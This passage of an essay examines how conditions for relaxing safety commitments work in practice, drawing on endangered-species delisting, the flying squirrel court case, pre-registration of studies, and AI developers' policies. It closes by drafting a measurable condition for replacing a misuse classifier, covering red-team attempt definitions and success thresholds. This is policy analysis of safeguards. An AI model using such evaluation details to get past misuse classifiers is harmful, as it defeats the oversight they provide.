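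This may have been a sensible way to end that pause. Evidence about K-12 could support a rule for most recombinant DNA work because so many laboratories used the same strain. Gain-of-function studies vary much more, so one reassuring experiment would not show that the next was safe. Case-by-case review can protect people if the reviewers are willing to refuse dangerous projects. Outsiders would need to see what the reviewers decided and why to learn whether it did, and the condition for ending the pause did not require such disclosure. OpenAI's promise to resume training in 2026 once it was confident in "additional safeguards" had a similar gap.

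The federal government has since replaced the 2017 system. In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend or review projects that might involve "dangerous" gain-of-function research. A July 2026 policy then ended federal funding for such work, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The policy bans funding for seven categories of research and sends possible cases to an independent board, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter regulation, told its writers that the policy could prove too loose or too strict. Other supporters of tighter rules feared that the policy's vague wording would cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

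The recombinant DNA guidelines may soon disappear as well. When NIH revised them in 1978, it allowed for dropping them once they were no longer needed. In August 2026 it proposed replacing them for a different reason. The draft in its *Request for Comment* (2026) is a single policy that would cover all biological hazards, whether or not they involve recombinant DNA, and reduce paperwork for low-risk research.

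## Measurable recovery criteria for endangered species

The US Endangered Species Act requires the government to state in advance what evidence would justify loosening protections. NIH had no such legal duty when it loosened its rules on recombinant DNA. Under the Act, the government must usually publish a recovery plan for each native species on its protected list. Since 1988 each plan has had to contain, as far as possible, "objective, measurable criteria which, when met, would result in" a decision to take the species off the list (delisting).

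### Two tests for one decision

The Act also has its own delisting test for every species. Officials must decide whether the species is still in danger of extinction, or likely to become so in the foreseeable future, because of any of five factors: habitat loss, overuse (such as hunting or collecting), disease or predation, inadequate regulation, or anything else that threatens its survival. They must base this decision solely on the best scientific and commercial data available. Congress added "solely" partly because it feared that agencies might declare species recovered too early, according to *Biological and Sociopolitical Sources of Uncertainty in Population Viability Analysis*.

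The criteria in a recovery plan are meant to turn this general test into checkable facts about one species. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Interim Recovery Planning Guidance* (2015) says that the criteria should cover threats as well as numbers, and that those on threats should be written in terms of the five factors. If a plan does this well, its criteria and the general test should usually give the same answer. But the guidance isn't binding, and the Society for Conservation Biology (2013) complained that agencies had worked for nearly forty years without any regulations on recovery planning.

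The Act has no rule for cases where the two tests give different results. For example, officials may believe a species has passed the five-factor test even though it has not met the criteria in its recovery plan.

### The flying squirrel's four criteria

That disagreement reached the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit in *Friends of Blackwater v. Salazar* (2012), a case about the West Virginia northern flying squirrel. The squirrel lives in high-elevation spruce forests, and logging and fires had destroyed much of its habitat by the early twentieth century. The US Fish and Wildlife Service listed it as endangered in 1985, when scientists had documented only ten living squirrels.

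The agency's 1990 recovery plan set four criteria. The first three had to be met before the squirrel could move from "endangered" to the less serious category of "threatened", and delisting required all four. In December 2007 the agency compared the criteria with its evidence in an internal analysis.

| Criterion in the 1990 plan | Agency's finding in 2007 |
|---|---|
| Stable or growing populations in at least 80 per cent of the recovery areas, based on sampling every two years for ten years | "Intent" met, using evidence that squirrels were still present |
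| Sufficient data on ecology and timber management to assure future protection | Met |
| Recovery areas managed in perpetuity, with enough habitat and corridors between them | "Intent" met, because 79 per cent of the habitat was likely to stay protected for the foreseeable future |
| High forests not threatened by introduced pests or pollution | Met |

The second criterion is hardly measurable, since people could disagree about what counts as "sufficient" data. The first is much more exact, because it required surveyors to find stable or growing populations in at least four of the plan's five recovery areas. Because it was so exact, outsiders could later see that the agency had departed from the plan.

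### Counting squirrels or finding them again

By 2006 biologists had caught 1,063 squirrels at 107 sites, compared with ten squirrels in 1985. The 2006 figure is a running total from two decades of searching and does not show how many squirrels were alive at any one time. When the agency proposed delisting, it cited an increase in the number of squirrels. It later conceded that this phrase was inaccurate because it had never estimated the population.

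A proper estimate would have been difficult. The agency thought one would require many thousands of nest boxes and traps. By 2001 it had also noticed that squirrels were less likely to use them in good forest, where they had plenty of natural dens and food, so catches could fall as the habitat improved.

The US Fish and Wildlife Service instead relied on "persistence", which it defined as continuing to catch squirrels over several generations at sites where they had been found before. These squirrels live about three years on average, so catching them at one site over five years implies that they are breeding there. The agency's *Final Rule Removing the Virginia Northern Flying Squirrel* (2008) reported persistence across roughly 80 per cent of the landscape and attributed the weaker evidence elsewhere to the difficulty of catching squirrels.

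Critics objected that squirrels can persist while their numbers fall. Suppose each site has 40 squirrels and surveyors have a 10 per cent chance of catching each one. They will catch at least one squirrel at 99 per cent of sites. If every site loses half its squirrels, they will still catch at least one at 88 per cent. Persistence is good evidence that a species has not collapsed, but surveyors who check only for persistence could easily miss a serious decline.

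The agency had also changed its view. In a 2003 draft of its review, it advised against any change in the squirrel's status, asked for more information on population trends and described habitat loss as continuing. In the final review, published in 2006, it recommended delisting. It had new evidence for the change, including a compilation of more than 20 years of surveys and a computer model of the habitat. The agency received 4,808 public comments on its proposal, mostly form letters objecting to it, and delisted the squirrel in August 2008.

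### Two courts, two answers

Five non-profit organisations and one individual sued. In *Friends of Blackwater v. Salazar* (March 2011), the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for them and cancelled the delisting. The agency had conceded that the squirrel did not meet the first and third criteria as written. Judge Emmet Sullivan held that setting them aside amounted to revising the plan, which the Act allows only after public notice and a chance to comment. The agency also argued that the first criterion was meant to show that populations were "robust", but Sullivan rejected this because robustness was not an objective, measurable standard.

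The agency restored the squirrel's protection and appealed. In August 2012 the appeals court reversed the ruling by two votes to one.

Judge Douglas Ginsburg, writing for the majority, began with the wording of the Act, which states that officials "shall" apply the five factors when they delist a species but does not tell them to apply the plan's criteria. The phrase "when met, would result" also leaves open what follows if a species does not meet the criteria. Congress could have written "only when met". Ginsburg thought one could reasonably read the criteria as a prediction of what the five-factor test would show.

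He also compared the plan to a map, which helps a traveller choose a route, and the five factors to the sign at the end of the road, which shows that the journey is over. He called a plan "a statement of intention, not a contract". He said the criteria were still useful because the public could measure progress against them while a species remained on the list.

The majority accepted persistence because the law requires officials to use the best data available. Nobody had population data, and officials did not have to carry out new studies.

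Judge Judith Rogers, dissenting, argued that the majority had overlooked another "shall". The Act states that officials shall *implement* recovery plans, which in her view meant meeting the criteria or revising them openly before delisting. If the agency could ignore a criterion when the time came, it would never have a reason to put a revision out for comment. She compared the plan to a pilot's flight plan. Outside an emergency, a pilot who wants to change course must get the new route cleared. (The majority replied that recovery, like an emergency, removes the need for the plan.)

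Rogers was especially critical of the 2007 analysis. The agency wrote it after the comment period had closed, and its lawyer could not tell the court where the public could have obtained a copy. The agency had asked people to comment on population size and trends, then based its decision on persistence. Rogers also thought persistence was the wrong test, because it shows that a species survives, whereas the Act's goal is recovery.

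She noted that only 36 of 105 sites seemed to have repeated catches over more than five years. Direct evidence of persistence therefore came from about a third of the sites, which makes the agency's figure of 80 per cent look less secure. Squirrels had not necessarily disappeared from the rest, since some sites may have had too few surveys.

Courts at the time deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, so the majority did not have to decide that its reading of the Act was the best one. The Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, so a court might decide the same dispute differently today.

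### Whether the departure was justified

The squirrel lost its protection again in March 2013, when the US Fish and Wildlife Service issued its *Reinstatement of Removal of the Virginia Northern Flying Squirrel* (2013). Because the criteria were published, the plaintiffs had been able to show exactly where the agency departed from its plan, which kept the squirrel on the list for about two more years but did not prevent the delisting. The agency's appeal to "intent" is also consistent with the view that conditions mainly supply excuses, because officials cited two criteria to justify a decision that those criteria, as written, did not support.

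But the agency may still have been right about the squirrel. Only five clusters of squirrels were known in 1990, and the plan reasonably aimed to protect all five for good. Surveyors later found two more. By 2008 the squirrel's range was about 85 per cent of its historical extent, and new rules in the Monongahela National Forest protected suitable habitat even where nobody had found a squirrel. Losing one of the original areas would have mattered much less than it had seemed in 1990, which is a good argument for relaxing the third criterion.

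The argument for dropping the first criterion is weaker. The plan already described the squirrels as "extremely difficult to collect and study", but it called for population trends anyway. The agency had learned more about where squirrels lived, but not whether their numbers were rising or falling.

After delisting a recovered species, the agency must monitor it for at least five years. The US Fish and Wildlife Service's *A brighter future for West Virginia’s rare flying squirrel* (2020) reported that the squirrel still lived in all seven areas and had turned up at new sites. Landowners and conservation groups had created, protected or restored more than 7,455 acres of habitat, while 285 acres had been lost. These results are encouraging, particularly on habitat, but they come from the agency that made the decision, and they mostly show where squirrels live, which leaves the population's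 size and trend uncertain. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Endangered Species Act Profile*, written while the squirrel was back on the list, described both its population size and recent trend as unknown.

The agency could have proposed the change publicly before acting on its new evidence. It finished its analysis of the criteria eight months before it delisted the squirrel, and the comment period on the delisting proposal had taken only 120 days, so it had time to publish the analysis, propose replacing population trends with persistence, and answer critics. Scientists who depart from a pre-registered plan can likewise disclose the change and defend it. Public comment might not have changed the result, but it would have let critics test the new standard before the agency relied on it, and it would have removed the main ground on which the agency lost in 2011.

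### How agencies write their criteria

Other species' recovery plans also had numerical criteria and weaknesses. *By the numbers* (Neel et al., 2012) examined the plans for 1,173 species. The plans described delisting as possible for 74 per cent of the species, leaving about 300 with no expected way off the list.

For 37 per cent of species, the plans required no more populations than had existed when the species was listed. Those populations might still have had to grow. For example, a plant with eight populations of 50 could keep the same eight and need 300 plants in each. The required number of individuals was higher than the number at listing for 93 per cent of species.

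More seriously, most of these higher targets were still below the level that scientists considered necessary for long-term survival, so a species could meet its target and remain in danger. This is a practical argument for the appeals court's reading of the Act, because officials who must apply the five factors can keep protecting a species after it has met a target that was too low.

*Raising the bar* (Pawluk, Fox and colleagues, 2019) scored the goals in 105 US recovery documents. Only 51 had a numerical target, and 53 aimed to raise the population above its current level. Just 36 did both, and none aimed to restore historic numbers. In Canada, only 27 of 103 documents had a numerical target.

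These figures probably understate how many US goals are measurable. Pawluk and colleagues counted "stable or increasing" as non-numerical, although surveyors can test for a trend. They also sampled 15 species from each of seven groups. Because 12 of the 15 birds had numerical targets but only one of the 15 invertebrates did, the overall share does not represent all US plans. Even so, many plans lacked a population figure three decades after Congress asked for measurable criteria.

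### How often agencies follow them

*Benchmark for the ESA* (Haines, Leu and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence on whether agencies follow their criteria. It reviews the official delisting documents for all 46 native species that the government had removed from the list as recovered by January 2020.

| Position at delisting | Species |
|---|---|
| Met every criterion in a completed plan | 27 |
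| Met the criteria only in part | 10 |
| Had no completed plan | 9 |

Of the species with a completed plan, 73 per cent met every criterion. That is a good record for criteria that do not legally bind the agency, but including the nine species without a completed plan lowers it to 59 per cent. The agencies also wrote the delisting documents themselves, and an official who wanted to delist a species would have had some freedom to decide that a vague criterion, such as the squirrel plan's demand for "sufficient" data, had been met.

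The study also can't show how often the criteria stopped officials from delisting a species. Haines and colleagues looked only at species that had left the list, so they missed any that officials wanted to delist but kept on the list because a criterion was unmet.

The paper reports two kinds of explanation for the ten partial cases. In some, a criterion was no longer relevant. In others, a species missed a single criterion, but officials decided that it had recovered adequately. Outsiders can check the first explanation by asking what has changed since the plan was written. The second requires much more trust in the officials' judgement, and measurable criteria were supposed to reduce the need for that trust.

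## How often people keep to criteria they fixed in advance

Most of the species that US officials declared recovered had met every criterion in their recovery plans. Scientists also fix criteria in advance for their own studies, but in one check of medical trials and another of psychology studies, nearly nine in ten departed from the plan somewhere without fully disclosing it. Fixing criteria can still improve the results, but the evidence for this is much better for detailed plans than for merely registering a study.

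### How pre-registration works

Researchers pre-register a study by posting their plan on a public third-party website that records the date. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) describes this as freezing decisions about a study before seeing the data, or ideally before collecting any. A full plan covers the hypothesis, measures, number of participants, reasons for excluding anyone and statistical analysis. Readers can later compare the plan with the published article.

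Preregistration is mainly meant to separate predictions from explanations that researchers think of after seeing the results, which *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) calls postdictions. Data that suggested an idea can't also test it. Researchers can mistake a postdiction for a prediction in good faith, because hindsight bias makes them feel they expected the result all along.

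A plan also limits the choices researchers can make after seeing the results. One is optional stopping, where they analyse the data as it arrives and stop collecting when they get the answer they want. Another is outcome switching, where they report a different measure of success from the one they fixed in advance.

Switching the main outcome can easily make a useless drug look good. Suppose a trial has 14 independent outcomes and the drug affects none of them. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, the chance that at least one outcome will show a significant benefit by luck is about 30 per cent. Researchers who can choose their main outcome at the end may then choose that one.

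Pre-registration allows changes. A trial that switches outcomes still complies with CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines that 585 medical journals endorse, if the researchers report every outcome they originally specified and declare and explain any change.

### Sixty-seven medical trials

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each article with the trial's protocol, the full plan written before the trial began, or with its entry in a public registry if no such protocol was public. Two researchers checked each trial, and a senior academic then repeated the work.

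Of the 67 trials, 58 had undeclared discrepancies. That figure makes compliance look worse than it was, because the average trial had about 14 outcomes and a single discrepancy was enough to include it in the 58. If researchers handled each outcome correctly 90 per cent of the time, independently, only 23 per cent of trials with 14 outcomes would have no discrepancies.

The articles correctly reported 76 per cent of the primary outcomes, the main measures of whether a treatment works, and 55 per cent of the secondary outcomes. The primary outcomes are a better guide to how researchers treat their most important promises. The articles also included 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new, more than five per trial.

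Goldacre and colleagues did not try to judge motives. Carelessness probably explains some of the discrepancies, but they cite a 2015 review of earlier checks that suggests it does not explain them all. Eight studies in that review examined the direction of the switching, and it favoured significant results in half the trials.

The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials.

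| Journal | Trials checked | Had a public protocol from before the trial | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 86 per cent | 96 per cent | 0 of 20 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 54 per cent | 82 per cent | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 13 per cent | 71 per cent | 16 of 20 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 0 per cent | 44 per cent | 5 of 5 |
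| *BMJ* | 3 | 0 per cent | 25 per cent | 2 of 2 |

Trials reported their primary outcomes more accurately in the journals where public protocols were more common. Authors may take more care when readers can see the full plan. But the comparison covers only five journals, and the *BMJ*'s percentage is based on four outcomes. Registry entries can also be vaguer than protocols, which would make trials without a public protocol look worse than they were.

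Editors at *Annals* raised that last objection, saying that registry entries are often outdated, vague or wrong. The criticism is fair for some entries, but it doesn't excuse authors from reporting discrepancies. If the registry and the protocol disagree, readers need to know which plan the authors followed. For one *Annals* trial, the team found three different sets of outcomes from the same period.

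The same editors wrote that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship" and that plans can turn out to be wrong. They can, but the guidelines already allow for that, and the complaint was that authors had changed their plans without saying so. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, although their articles reported dozens of unplanned ones.

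The *New England Journal* also denied that it had ever required authors to comply with CONSORT, despite appearing on the list of journals that endorse it. It argued that any interested reader could compare the article with the plan. The same argument supports publishing conditions for loosening a safety commitment, but in the project this comparison took a trained team between one and seven hours per trial. Two of the five journals published none of the team's letters about the discrepancies it found, and *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish one.

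### Deviations in psychology

Claesen and colleagues examined every article that received a pre-registration badge from the journal *Psychological Science* from February 2015 to November 2017, a total of 23 articles with 38 plans. These psychologists had more reason than most to follow their plans, since they had volunteered to pre-register and the journal had given their articles a badge for it.

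The raters could not properly check 11 of the plans. For four, they could not be sure which document was the final plan. The other seven lacked basic details, most often the statistical analysis. Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plans completely and one disclosed all its deviations. The other 24 had at least one deviation that the authors had not fully disclosed.

Undisclosed changes were most common in the analysis (13 studies) and in the rules for excluding participants (12 studies). Changes to these parts of a plan can alter a result the most, though Claesen and colleagues did not test whether they had. Some changes to other parts of the plans were trivial. For example, one team planned to test 80 children, tested 81 by mistake and disclosed the mistake.

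The raters gave authors the benefit of the doubt when a plan was vague, so the true number of deviations could be higher. A vague plan is also easier to comply with. One plan listed possible predictors for a statistical model but didn't specify the model itself, and the raters counted the model in the article as consistent with the plan. It would be similarly hard to judge whether a relaxation condition with no threshold had been met.

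I doubt many of these authors meant to mislead anyone. They were among the first in their field to pre-register, nobody reviewed their plans, and the badge form had a place to declare deviations. Even with good intentions and a public plan, they did not always disclose every deviation.

### Whether advance criteria change the results

Pre-registration seems to have an effect even if researchers often depart from their plans. The most striking evidence is *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Only two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards did.

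All the later trials were on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and none of the earlier ones were. Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations. About 60 per cent of trials in both periods used a placebo, so the difference does not seem to come from later trials comparing new drugs with effective existing ones, which would make a benefit harder to show. Improvements in how trials were run should have led them to find more real benefits, not fewer.

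Their best evidence is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. Had the researchers been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, 12 to 14 of these trials (48 to 56 per cent) could have reported success, close to the 57 per cent of the earlier period.

This makes outcome switching a plausible but unproven explanation. Every trial moved from one system to the other at about the same time, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have contributed, including a shortage of effective new heart drugs. Researchers on 18 of the 25 later trials must also have registered after the work had begun, because those trials received their first funding before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened.

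Registered Reports are a stricter form of pre-registration. Reviewers assess the plan before the study begins, and the journal agrees to publish the article whatever the result, so authors have much less reason to look for a positive one.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles that tested a hypothesis. The ordinary articles were a random sample of those found by searching 633 journals for variants of the phrase "test the hypothesis". The first hypothesis in the article received support in 44 per cent of the Registered Reports and 96 per cent of the ordinary articles. Some of the gap could arise because researchers choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas, but psychologists' ordinary hypotheses are unlikely to be right 96 per cent of the time.

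The evidence for ordinary pre-registration in psychology is weaker. *Preregistration in practice* (2023) summarises two earlier comparisons in which pre-registered studies had a lower share of positive results, 64 against 79 per cent in one and 48 against 66 per cent in the other. Both comparisons mixed Registered Reports with ordinary pre-registered studies. The paper's own comparison of 193 pre-registered studies with 193 related ones did not find a lower share of positive results in the pre-registered studies.

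Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, offer a likely reason for such mixed findings. In economics, researchers can register a trial with only an outline. They do not have to attach a pre-analysis plan, which sets out the hypotheses and how they will be tested, and the registry does not vet the plans they do attach.

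One study checked 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials for p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until the result becomes significant. One of its methods was to compare the number of results that just reached significance with the number that just missed it. Without manipulation the two numbers should be similar, so an excess of results that just reached significance is suspicious.

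| Type of article | Number | Evidence of less p-hacking than in unregistered trials |
|---|---|---|
| Registered with a pre-analysis plan | 44 | Yes, around the 5 per cent threshold |
| Registered without one | 39 | No |

Registration alone made no detectable difference. Trials whose registration discussed the sample size needed also showed less p-hacking, which again suggests that detail matters. Brodeur and colleagues think many economists wrongly treat registration as a sign of credibility. If so, a registered study without a real plan could mislead readers more than an unregistered one, because they would trust it more.

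### Which of these designs can show cause

None of these studies randomly assigned researchers to fix their criteria in advance, which would be the best way to measure the effect. Kaplan and Irvin compared two periods but had no comparison group of trials that stayed unregistered. In the psychology and economics comparisons, careful researchers may have been more likely to write detailed plans, and they would have produced cleaner results anyway. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit might not last if journals made plans compulsory, because authors with no interest in a plan would then write one to satisfy the rule.

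A change in the rules can give stronger evidence if it affects some studies and not others. Brodeur and colleagues cite two studies of registration requirements in medicine. Oostrom (2022) found that the requirements reduced the tendency of drug trials to favour the sponsor's product. Fang and Humphreys (2015) found no change in the pattern of results near the threshold for significance after medical journals began requiring registration. Both findings could be right, because the studies measured different effects.

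Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, write that parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic powers, had a prototype of Registered Reports long before mainstream psychology did, and that these reports contained fewer significant results than ordinary articles. If psychic powers don't exist, no idea in the field is more promising than another, so it is harder to attribute the difference to researchers registering their less promising ideas, as sceptics could in most fields. The difference may still have arisen because the researchers who registered were more careful.

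### Committing before seeing the evidence

Psychologists have run randomised experiments on the narrower question of whether committing to a standard first changes how people judge evidence. These experiments are based on the theory that people adjust a standard, or their reading of the evidence, to support what they already prefer, and rarely ignore the standard outright.

*Elastic Justification* (Hsee, 1996) distinguishes factors that people think they should consider from factors that they want to consider but know they should not. The improper factor can influence a decision more when the proper evidence is vague. Suppose a manager would like to hire a friend, and the job requires a test score of 70. A score of exactly 65 rules the friend out. If the manager knows only that the score was between 60 and 75, the manager can easily conclude that the friend probably passed. Nobody seems to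 have published a direct replication of Hsee's experiments, so the theory is plausible but not well tested.

In the best-known experiment on committing in advance, published in 2005, Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to assess a man or a woman for a traditionally male job, such as police chief. The assessors saw the same strengths in both, but they changed their view of what the job required to suit the man. They treated toughness as most important when he was tough, and communication as most important when he was good at communicating. The bias disappeared when assessors had to rate the importance of each quality before learning the candidate's sex.

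Part of this evidence has not held up, which weakens its support for relaxation conditions. In *Creative destruction in science*, Tierney, Hardy and colleagues (2020), including Uhlmann, repeated the first of the 2005 experiments on a much larger sample, adding material from a later experiment. This time male assessors slightly favoured women, and overall the candidate's sex did not change which qualities people thought important. Of 194 researchers who had forecast the result, 184 expected the men to discriminate against women.

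Attitudes may have changed in 15 years, or the original result may have been a fluke of small samples. The new study did not repeat the step in which assessors committed to criteria, and without the original bias that step would have had little to remove. People who considered themselves especially objective did adjust the criteria, which still fits the theory, but they did so in favour of women.

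An experiment in Ebersole (2019), *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, provides better evidence. Parents and people who expected to become parents read about two studies that compared day care with care at home, used different methods and reached opposite conclusions. Participants who read the results straight away tended to prefer whichever method supported what they already believed. Participants who had to say which method they considered more valid before reading the results did not show this bias.

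Tierney and colleagues reanalysed this experiment to see whether people favoured evidence that matched their beliefs or their hopes. Some participants believed that home care was better but were using day care, or planned to, so they had reason to hope that they were wrong. An earlier, smaller study had found that such people favoured evidence that matched their hopes, but in this experiment they favoured evidence that matched their beliefs. They showed no wishful thinking, so committing to a method could not reduce it.

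These experiments support only part of the case for AI developers publishing their conditions. Staff who sincerely believe their model is safe may take a bad test result more seriously if they have already agreed that the test is a good one. The experiments give much less reason to think that commitment also reduces the influence of money or competition. Roy, Cocco and colleagues (2024), who study discrimination in how people evaluate one another, similarly describe the evidence on preventing biased evaluations as limited and scattered across many methods and populations.

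### From a study to a company's own commitment

The difference in economics between registering a study and also writing a detailed analysis plan probably applies to AI commitments too. Anthropic's competitor clause resembled registration alone, because outsiders could learn from it roughly what Anthropic would consider, but not how it would decide. The sixfold safety margin in its 2023 policy was closer to a pre-analysis plan. If the difference does apply, a vague condition may not improve the decision, but may still make the company look more constrained than it is.

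The rule about declaring changes also works well for AI safety commitments. A developer may have good reasons to depart from a condition, as the wildlife agency may have had with the flying squirrel, but readers can weigh them only if the developer identifies the change. Anthropic introduced the competitor clause in 2024 without listing it among the notable changes, which is roughly what the trial authors did with their 365 undeclared outcomes.

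A developer's tests have no natural end, whereas a clinical trial stops after recruiting a planned number of patients, and running another takes years and a great deal of money. A developer can retest a model the next day, and often should, because a failed test may lead to a repair that needs checking. But if the developer keeps retesting an unchanged system, the system may eventually pass by chance, as with optional stopping. Outsiders can tell these cases apart only if they know about every attempt.

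Outsiders usually won't know whether a developer kept to its criteria, because the developer controls the data. Goldacre and colleagues could check trials against their plans only because the plans and the articles were both public. Anthropic and OpenAI publish their policies and long reports on their models, but they choose which results to include. Registered Reports address a similar problem by having the journal decide whether to publish a study before anyone knows the result. A developer could similarly give an outside body the design of a test and agree that the body will publish the result, whatever it is.

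Financial interest doesn't clearly distinguish drug trials from AI safety commitments. Drug companies also profit when a trial shows a benefit, yet they contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later heart trials, and only two of the 25 showed one. Evidently, people can keep to criteria fixed in advance even when a company has a financial interest in the result. But a public agency was the main funder of those trials, and a drug company can't approve its own product for sale. An AI developer that judges whether it has met its own condition for loosening a commitment pays for the test, runs it and decides what the result permits.

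Having an outsider make the judgement would help, but the medical journals were outsiders too. They had no drug to sell and had publicly endorsed the reporting rules, yet they let most of the discrepancies through and then rejected 35 of the 58 letters the COMPare team sent them. The team bypassed the journals by posting its letters and its assessment of every trial on its own website. An outside reviewer of an AI company would need the same freedom to publish, which a confidentiality agreement could easily remove.

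## What the cases share, and a condition drafted with numbers

The table below applies the five questions to the main cases. Nobody has yet had to apply the conditions in rows marked "proposal" or "unfinished", so those rows provide no evidence of how conditions work in practice.

| Case | What would loosen or end it | Public first? | Could outsiders tell? | Who judged? | Met at the time? | Cited by those who loosened it? |
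|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: sixfold safety margin | Evidence | Yes | Partly | Anthropic | No known use, dropped in 2024 | – |
| Anthropic: return from ASL-3 to ASL-2 | Evidence | Yes | No | Anthropic | No, safeguards stayed | Not loosened |
| Anthropic: competitor clause | Competitor | Yes | No | Anthropic | Unclear | No, policy amended instead |
| Anthropic: Appendix A delays | Evidence, or loss of the lead | Yes | No | Anthropic | No known use | – |
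| OpenAI: clause on rivals | Competitor | Yes | Partly | OpenAI | Apparently never used | – |
| OpenAI: halt for Critical models | New safeguards | Yes | No | OpenAI | By OpenAI's account | Yes |
| Anthropic: Mythos Preview | New safeguards | Only as a plan | No | Anthropic | No standard to meet | Pointed to new safeguards |
| OpenAI: September 2026 pause | New safeguards | Yes | No | OpenAI | By OpenAI's account | Yes, three weeks later |
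| Anthropic: November 2026 holds (unfinished) | Evidence or a date | Yes | Dates only | Anthropic | Unfinished | – |
| OpenAI: rising capability limits (proposal) | Evidence | No figures yet | Not yet | Not settled | Proposal | – |
| *Coordinated Pausing* (proposal) | Evidence | No figures yet | Not yet | Depends on the version | Proposal | – |
| Ban on superintelligence (proposal) | Scientific and public support | No figures yet | Partly | Not named | Proposal | – |
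| Amazon: police moratorium | Date | Yes | Yes | No judge needed | Extended before the date | Not loosened |
| Microsoft: police moratorium | National law | Yes | Partly | Not named | Apparently no such law | Not loosened |
| Axon: face matching | Evidence | Yes, by its board | Partly | The board, later Axon | Not shown | No |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | Evidence or containment | Yes | No | The scientists themselves | Probably not | In effect, the part on containment |
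| Gain-of-function funding pause | Process | Yes | Yes | US government | Yes | Yes |
| Flying squirrel | Evidence | Yes | Mostly | Wildlife agency, then courts | Two of four criteria as written | Yes, by their "intent" |
| All 37 recovered species with completed plans | Evidence | Yes | Varied | Government agencies | 27 in full | Yes |
| 67 medical trials (a parallel, not a loosening) | Plan fixed before the data | Yes | Yes, with hours of work | Authors, then journals | 9 had no undeclared changes | Mostly not |

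### Triggers, judges and exact wording

The conditions that outsiders could check most easily were the least related to danger. Anyone could see that Amazon's year was nearly over or that the government had adopted a new policy on gain-of-function research, but neither fact made the technology safer. Conditions based on evidence address the danger, but most were too vague for outsiders to apply, and the developer usually held the evidence.

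Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have invoked its clause on competitors. Anthropic loosened its policy anyway, by amending it.

Leaving aside the proposals, Anthropic and OpenAI judged for themselves whether their conditions in the table had been met. An outsider reversed only one loosening in the table, the squirrel's delisting. A court could compare the agency's evidence with an exact criterion and had the power to enforce it, though the reversal lasted only until the appeal. Anthropic's sixfold margin was exact, but no outsider could stop the company from dropping it. Axon had an outside board, but the board had set no figures and could not block a product. A condition seems to need both exact terms and a judge with the power to enforce them.

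That conclusion rests on few cases. One law required both the exact criteria and the outside judge, so the table can't be used to separate their effects. The table also includes more commitments that people loosened or disputed than ones they kept without dispute.

The default also mattered when the evidence was unclear. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards stayed on because the policy required evidence to remove them. Anthropic chose the opposite default for its January training run.

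When people loosened a commitment without clearly meeting its condition, they either ignored the condition (Anthropic and Axon) or interpreted it generously (the wildlife agency and the biologists at Asilomar). A better-drafted condition would make both harder to do.

### Drafting a condition for one safeguard

Suppose a developer runs every question about dangerous pathogens through a broad misuse classifier, which stops most dangerous requests but also turns away many students and vaccine researchers. The developer wants to replace it with a narrower classifier, and promises to do so only "when safeguards are good enough". The company and its figures are invented, but the wording of the promise is close to what OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026.

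The condition first needs a measure. A natural one is the share of harmful requests that get a useful answer from the system *with the narrow filter*. Tests with the broad filter still on would be weak evidence of what happens after the change.

The developer must also define what counts as one attempt. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows why, using Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts had produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, and Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers therefore could not calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is the rate that matters most to users.

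In this draft, an attempt is one request in a new session, with one answer. It succeeds if the answer gives at least half the help that the unfiltered model would give. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose a similar scale in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, where 0 is no help and 1 is as much help as the model gives without safeguards. The cut-off matters because, with a lower one, more attempts against the same system would count as successes.

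The next part of the condition is the threshold, which here is fewer than one success in 1,000 attempts. Ideally the developer would derive this number from the harm it is trying to prevent, using a method described by Clymer and colleagues. Experts estimate how many people a year would seriously attempt an attack, how long they would persist, and how likely they would be to succeed with and without the model. The developer then works out how far the risk falls when attackers must also spend time evading the safeguards.

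Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also concludes that relating red-team results to overall risk needs more research. The figure of one in 1,000 is therefore partly a judgement, but publishing it lets critics argue that it should be one in 10,000.

### What a clean test shows

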